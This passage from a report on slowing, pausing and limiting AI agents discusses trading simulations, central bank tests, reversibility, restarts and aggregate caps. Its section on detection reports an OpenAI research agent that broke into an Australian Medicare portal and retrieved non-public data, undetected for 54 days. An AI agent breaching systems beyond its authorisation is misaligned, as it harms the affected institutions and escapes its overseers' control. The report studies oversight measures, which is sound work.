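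The Gemini agents could still trade as much over the hour as they would have without controls, provided the cap on each holding was raised to 600 shares. They apparently traded later. This delay did little harm in the simulation, but it could do more if an agent had to make an urgent payment or hedge a loss.

These results support limits that take effect before people investigate. Few designers seem to have adopted them. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model.

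### Other simulations

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage investment portfolios for many clients. The agents follow rules based on measurements of real language models. Kohli measures how far the agents push the whole market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods.

Agents that checked every portfolio daily and traded at once pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as an automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. This comparison is rough because the monthly adviser also ignored small changes in a portfolio, and one of the estimates was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

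The effect of trading speed is clearer when nothing else changes. Spreading each trade over five days reduced the worst falls by 24 per cent, and spreading it over ten days reduced them by 36 per cent. Giving agents different thresholds for cutting risk reduced them by 52 per cent. Replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference, because most of the selling came from automatic risk rules that agents shared even when they used different models.

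Both simulations suggest that the main danger is many agents acting at once, and that delay is only one way to prevent that. Both also represent other investors with simple formulas, so neither shows how human traders or rival programs would adapt to the agents.

Central banks have begun their own tests. The Bank of England told Parliament it would look for herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also working with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes their plan to compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market.

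The planned report from the BIS's *Project Logos* will cover what makes agents act alike, whether stress amplifies their behaviour, and which interventions change it. It could include the first official evidence on throttles for AI traders. As of June 2026, the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not published any results.

### Markets have an alarm that other agents lack

A stock market is an unusually convenient place to stop an automated system. Everyone can see the same price, traders can offset most mistaken trades, and one exchange can halt trading for all its users. Orders have a standard form, and an auction marks when trading restarts. Most other work that organisations give to AI agents lacks several of these features.

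Market prices help most with noticing a problem. Knight Capital's staff saw an unexplained position soon after trading began, and a 7 per cent price fall can trigger a market-wide halt even if nobody knows the cause. By contrast, an AI agent that copies private files may not change anything that people are monitoring.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the safeguards of its public models. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

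Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released by the Australian government.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
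| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took another month to report the breach, and sent the report to an address for public tip-offs that the agency's staff checked once a day. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agent did not access individuals' medical records. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

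Slowing this agent would have made almost no difference. If the intrusion took an hour, the agent would have had to work about 1,300 times more slowly for the intrusion to still be under way 54 days later. An alarm on the agent's first attempt to reach non-public data could have given people a chance to stop it, and a rule blocking such attempts would not have needed anyone to respond. After the intrusion, the main delays came from the time people took to decide whom to tell and to notice the message.

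People took about ten minutes to notice the problem in the Citigroup failures and up to 54 days in the AI agent cases. A delay that would be more than long enough on an exchange can therefore be useless for an agent that nobody is monitoring. A throttle would be more useful for agents that set off alarms quickly, as some do by taking a website offline.

### Undoing an agent's work

Wang and Saxena consider trading losses highly irreversible because a trader can't make a counterparty return the money. But a trader who buys the wrong shares can usually sell them again and knows how much the mistake cost. Exchanges can also cancel clearly erroneous trades, as they did after the crash of May 2010.

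Other mistakes can't be reversed with an opposite transaction. An agent with the right permissions can delete a company's database in seconds, and without a recent backup, no amount of money will recover the records. A lawyer whose agent sends a confidential document to the other side can't make them forget what they have read. A throttle is more useful in such cases, but only if it makes the agent wait before the irreversible step. Slowing every step equally would add the same delay to thousands of harmless ones.

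A database, for example, could hold each deletion for an hour while the data remain available. This resembles an asymmetric speed bump, except that an hour is long enough for a person to act. The software would have to recognise a deletion, though, and an agent can destroy data in other ways, such as overwriting them.

Wang and Saxena's comparison of seven fields also shows that many people already have time to check. They rate harm as fast in trading and cryptocurrency, moderate in healthcare, software and payments, and slow in law. Lawyers can check a document at any time before they file it, yet courts have punished some for citing cases that a chatbot invented. A slower chatbot would not have helped those who did not look up the cases.

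### Who can stop an agent, and what to look for

An exchange can stop trading in a share by switching off one matching engine, and US exchanges have agreed to pause together. No one has equivalent authority over agents that run on many companies' computers, as noted in the plans for AI circuit breakers.

Model providers could partly fill this role. According to figures Kohli cites, one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers received 88 per cent of business spending on access to models. A provider could in principle slow or stop every agent that uses its model, but doing so would interrupt much useful work and would not affect agents that run on models their owners have downloaded.

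Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that agents' effect on a market depends less on how intelligent they are than on how closely their actions are linked, which systems they share, and how much supervisors can see. The framework is theoretical and does not test slowing agents down, but it suggests why the same delay might work well on one exchange and poorly for agents spread across many firms.

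Limits are easier to write when every action has the same form. A share order specifies a share, a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so software can reject any order above $2 billion. Options orders are more complicated. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells one option and buys another as protection, so it can lose at most $400. Without the protective option, it can lose $9,900. A limit on order size would not catch this mistake, because the extra risk comes from the missing option.

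A coding agent's commands vary even more. The command to delete a temporary file may be nearly identical to the one that deletes a customer database. The important difference is what the file contains, and a rate limit doesn't take that into account. A limit on permissions would work better, because it could let the agent delete files only in its own workspace. Payments are closer to share orders, and Wang and Saxena point out that banks already apply transaction limits and fraud checks to every payer, human or machine.

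### When to restart

The auction that reopens trading after a pause gives everyone a clear and fairly objective signal, although it does not prove that the underlying problem is solved. There is no such signal when an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files. The pause can also leave the work in a dangerous state, with some files in two places and others in neither.

A pause may also leave the cause of an agent's mistake in its memory. Many agents save notes or other records and use them in later tasks. Four of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined saved these records without checking their contents. If someone pauses an agent for 15 minutes after it acts on a false note, the agent can read the same note and repeat the mistake when it resumes.

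Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of the agent's state, finding the bad information, and replaying the task with clean data. The agent should then restart with tighter limits. Real oversight of this kind could take anything from minutes to weeks. A fixed pause is suitable only as a first step, and the agent should stay off until someone has finished these checks.

Restarting an agent could be simpler for some work than it is on an exchange. A company can run a coding agent in a test environment, inspect the result, and let it continue only if the software still works. An exchange can't rerun a real afternoon of trading to see whether a repaired program behaves better.

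### A limit on each agent does not limit the total

Most throttles limit one program or one firm. If the number of agents grows, their combined activity can still overwhelm the people or systems that have to deal with it:

greatest total = number of agents × limit for each agent

The reviewer in the earlier example could check 15 actions an hour. A limit of three actions an hour for each agent would keep five agents within that capacity, but ten agents could produce 30 actions an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. An agent that can start other agents could exceed the reviewer's capacity even faster.

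In Wang and Saxena's simulation, no agent started with more than 300 shares. The false headline crashed the market in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200, and 100 per cent with 300. Those 300 agents together held 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 in the smaller outside sale, which lowered the price by only 2.6 per cent. The 300-share limit, though it looked strict for a single investor, did little to protect the market because so many agents sold at about the same time.

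Submissions to a conference could grow in the same way despite a limit on each author. Suppose 400 authors normally submit two papers each, and the organisers set a limit of five per author. If AI tools help each author write four, the conference receives 1,600 papers instead of 800 without anyone breaking the rule, and a review committee of the same size has twice as much to read.

A limit on the total avoids this problem. Kohli tested a rule that took effect when the agents' combined trading passed a set share of normal volume, and then capped that trading at a lower share. The rule reduced the worst falls by 27 to 59 per cent, depending on how strict it was. The strictest version restricted trading on more than half of all days. A moderate version took effect on only 0.7 per cent of days when it was combined with slower trading and more varied risk thresholds. Together, the three measures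 reduced the worst falls by 63 per cent.

Enforcing such a limit requires knowing the total, but competing firms may not want to reveal their clients' trades. Kohli suggests that each firm submit only a sum. Software would then combine the sums and add a little random noise. With a million or more clients, the limit worked as well as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many ordinary days.

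One faulty agent could use up a shared limit and leave the others unable to act, so a limit on the total works best alongside a limit on each agent. For human review, the total would be the cap on reviewers' workload that the Australian framework recommends, and each agent's share would shrink as the organisation added agents.
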